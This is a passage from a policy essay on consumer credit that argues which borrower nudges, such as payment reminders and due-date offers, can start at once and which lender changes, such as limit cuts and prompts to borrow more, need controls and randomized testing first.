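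Chater and Loewenstein acknowledge that Thaler and Sunstein have long presented nudges as a complement to taxes and regulation, not a replacement. Defenders of nudges can also point to pensions, where automatic enrolment has raised saving. Chater and Loewenstein accept that nudges can be useful alongside rules, and that many changes to systems fail or backfire. The two sides mostly disagree about whether nudges or changes to systems deserve more money and attention. Chater and Loewenstein also cite a review that found individual green behaviour only slightly reduces support for policy, so this crowding out may be real but not very important.

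The evidence from consumer credit is mixed. Congress put the 36-month disclosure and the fee limits in the same law. The FCA tested its repayment nudges between 2016 and 2018, and card issuers had to follow its rules on persistent debt from September 2018. An interest in borrowers' behaviour did not prevent rules for lenders in either case, although the rules might have been stronger without it.

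But Chater and Loewenstein have reason to worry that nudges will replace regulation. According to UNSW BusinessThink, the Australian study raises the possibility of using compulsory notifications instead of price regulation or bans on some fees. A duty to notify customers is still a control on the lender, but it is a light one, and an industry that wanted to avoid a cap on fees would have good reason to recommend it.

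Nudges are also easier to test than changes to whole systems. Regulators can send different letters to people at random, but they can rarely give each person a different tax system. Chater and Loewenstein think this pushes policymakers towards small changes. Automated lending is an exception, because a lender can exempt random accounts from a credit-limit rule almost as easily as it can send two versions of a text message.

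Several authors come close to arguing that controls should come first in consumer finance. Chater and Loewenstein quote the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who argued in 2008 that financial education blames consumers for their difficulties and deflects calls for effective regulation. Aggarwal (2021), writing for the IMF, warned that using machine-learning models in lending without rigorous testing and meaningful human oversight could reinforce discrimination. But Aggarwal also credits apps that automatically save money or pay down debt with helping people overcome bad habits. The argument therefore supports testing a lending model before its release, but it doesn't imply that every helpful tool should wait for new rules.

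Automatic saving may not reduce expensive debt. In *Does Saving Cause Borrowing?*, Medina and Pagel studied an experiment that encouraged 3.1 million bank customers to save. The most responsive customers spent less and saved 4.9% more. Reassuringly, they did not borrow to save, but their credit card debt stayed the same because they did not use the money to repay it.

### What waiting costs

Delaying a reminder can cost borrowers more than sending it. If the simpler Mint message would save each user $25 in fees over four months, a four-month delay would cost 10,000 similar users about $250,000. A regulator that held back the message until it had finished writing rules on credit limits would be withholding something that mostly helps borrowers. The possible harm from the message is also fairly easy to find and stop.

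A lender can test a limit cut on a small random group of borrowers and expand it only if they do no worse than the others, so putting controls first need not delay action for years. In the earlier audit example, a lender cut 9,500 limits, left 500 unchanged, and found that the cuts caused about 285 extra defaults. If it had instead cut 500 limits at random and left 9,500 unchanged, the cuts would have caused about 15 extra defaults. The lender would have learned almost as much, because the standard error would have risen only from 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

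Postponing the cuts would cost a lender little. At the $10.80 an account calculated earlier for cuts that have no effect on default, postponing 9,000 of them would forgo about $97,000. A lender could make the more serious objection that some borrowers need protection from their own spending, but it does not know which borrowers those are.

A borrower can delete an unhelpful reminder, but if she defaults because of a limit cut, restoring the limit a year later will not remove the default from her credit file. So the claim that waiting does less harm than acting is probably right for tighter terms but wrong for most reminders.

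Controls should be in place before lenders send messages that encourage borrowing, just as they should be before lenders tighten terms. A borrower who accepts a larger limit when she is short of cash may carry the debt for years, and the lender earns interest on it whether or not the borrowing helped her. She loses little if the lender waits to advertise the credit, as long as she can still apply for it herself.

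### Help that can start at once

A middle position would let lenders offer low-risk help immediately but require controls before they change terms or send sales prompts. This fits the evidence better than making all nudges wait. It needs care, because a lender may describe almost anything as help.

| Action | When the lender could start | What it should measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder when the account can cover the payment | Now | Late and overdraft fees together |
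| Offer of a later due date that the borrower can accept or ignore | Now | Missed payments on this loan and other bills |
| Automatic payments above the minimum by default | After a trial | Total debt, missed payments and overdrafts |
| Prompt to borrow more or use unspent credit | After controls are in place | Debt and financial difficulty a year later |
| Limit cut or larger required payment | After controls are in place, starting with a small random group | Defaults compared with unchanged accounts |

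A rule that every change to credit terms must wait until a regulator has approved the lender's whole system would be too broad, because it would delay offers of a later due date without helping borrowers. Moving a due date changes the contract, but in the Indonesian trial, setting it just after payday reduced late payment, and a borrower who chooses the new date herself can judge whether it suits her.

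A sales prompt can look much like a reminder. "You have $400 available for emergencies" sounds reassuring, but it invites the borrower to take on debt. The simplest test is whether the borrower would owe more if she did what the message suggests. If she would, the lender should treat the message as a sales prompt, whatever its tone. An offer to pay this month's instalment with a new loan would also count.

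Lenders could also abuse permission to start reminders early. A lender might send thousands of them, show the regulator a high response rate, and argue that stricter rules on limits are unnecessary. Regulators can prevent this by refusing to count messages sent or opened as evidence of good outcomes. They could also require the lender to leave a small comparison group without reminders for a few months, and to stop sending reminders to any group whose total fees rise. In Brazil, this last rule would have stopped reminders to people with a history of overdrafts but allowed them for everyone else.

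Low-risk help will still not be enough for some of the people who need it most. The Mint warnings did little for users on the lowest incomes, and the British customers who ran out of cash could not repay faster no matter how the lender presented their options. To help these people, the lender has to change the payment amount or date, waive a fee, or lower the rate.

A borrower whose wage is late has a temporary shortage of cash, and a message could solve part of the problem. On March 2, the lender could write: "Your $50 payment is due on March 5. If your pay is late, you can move the payment to March 12 without a fee." The lender could send this without a new law. The message should not mention the $400 she could still borrow, and the lender should keep her limit at $2,000 until it has evidence that a cut would not make her more likely to default.
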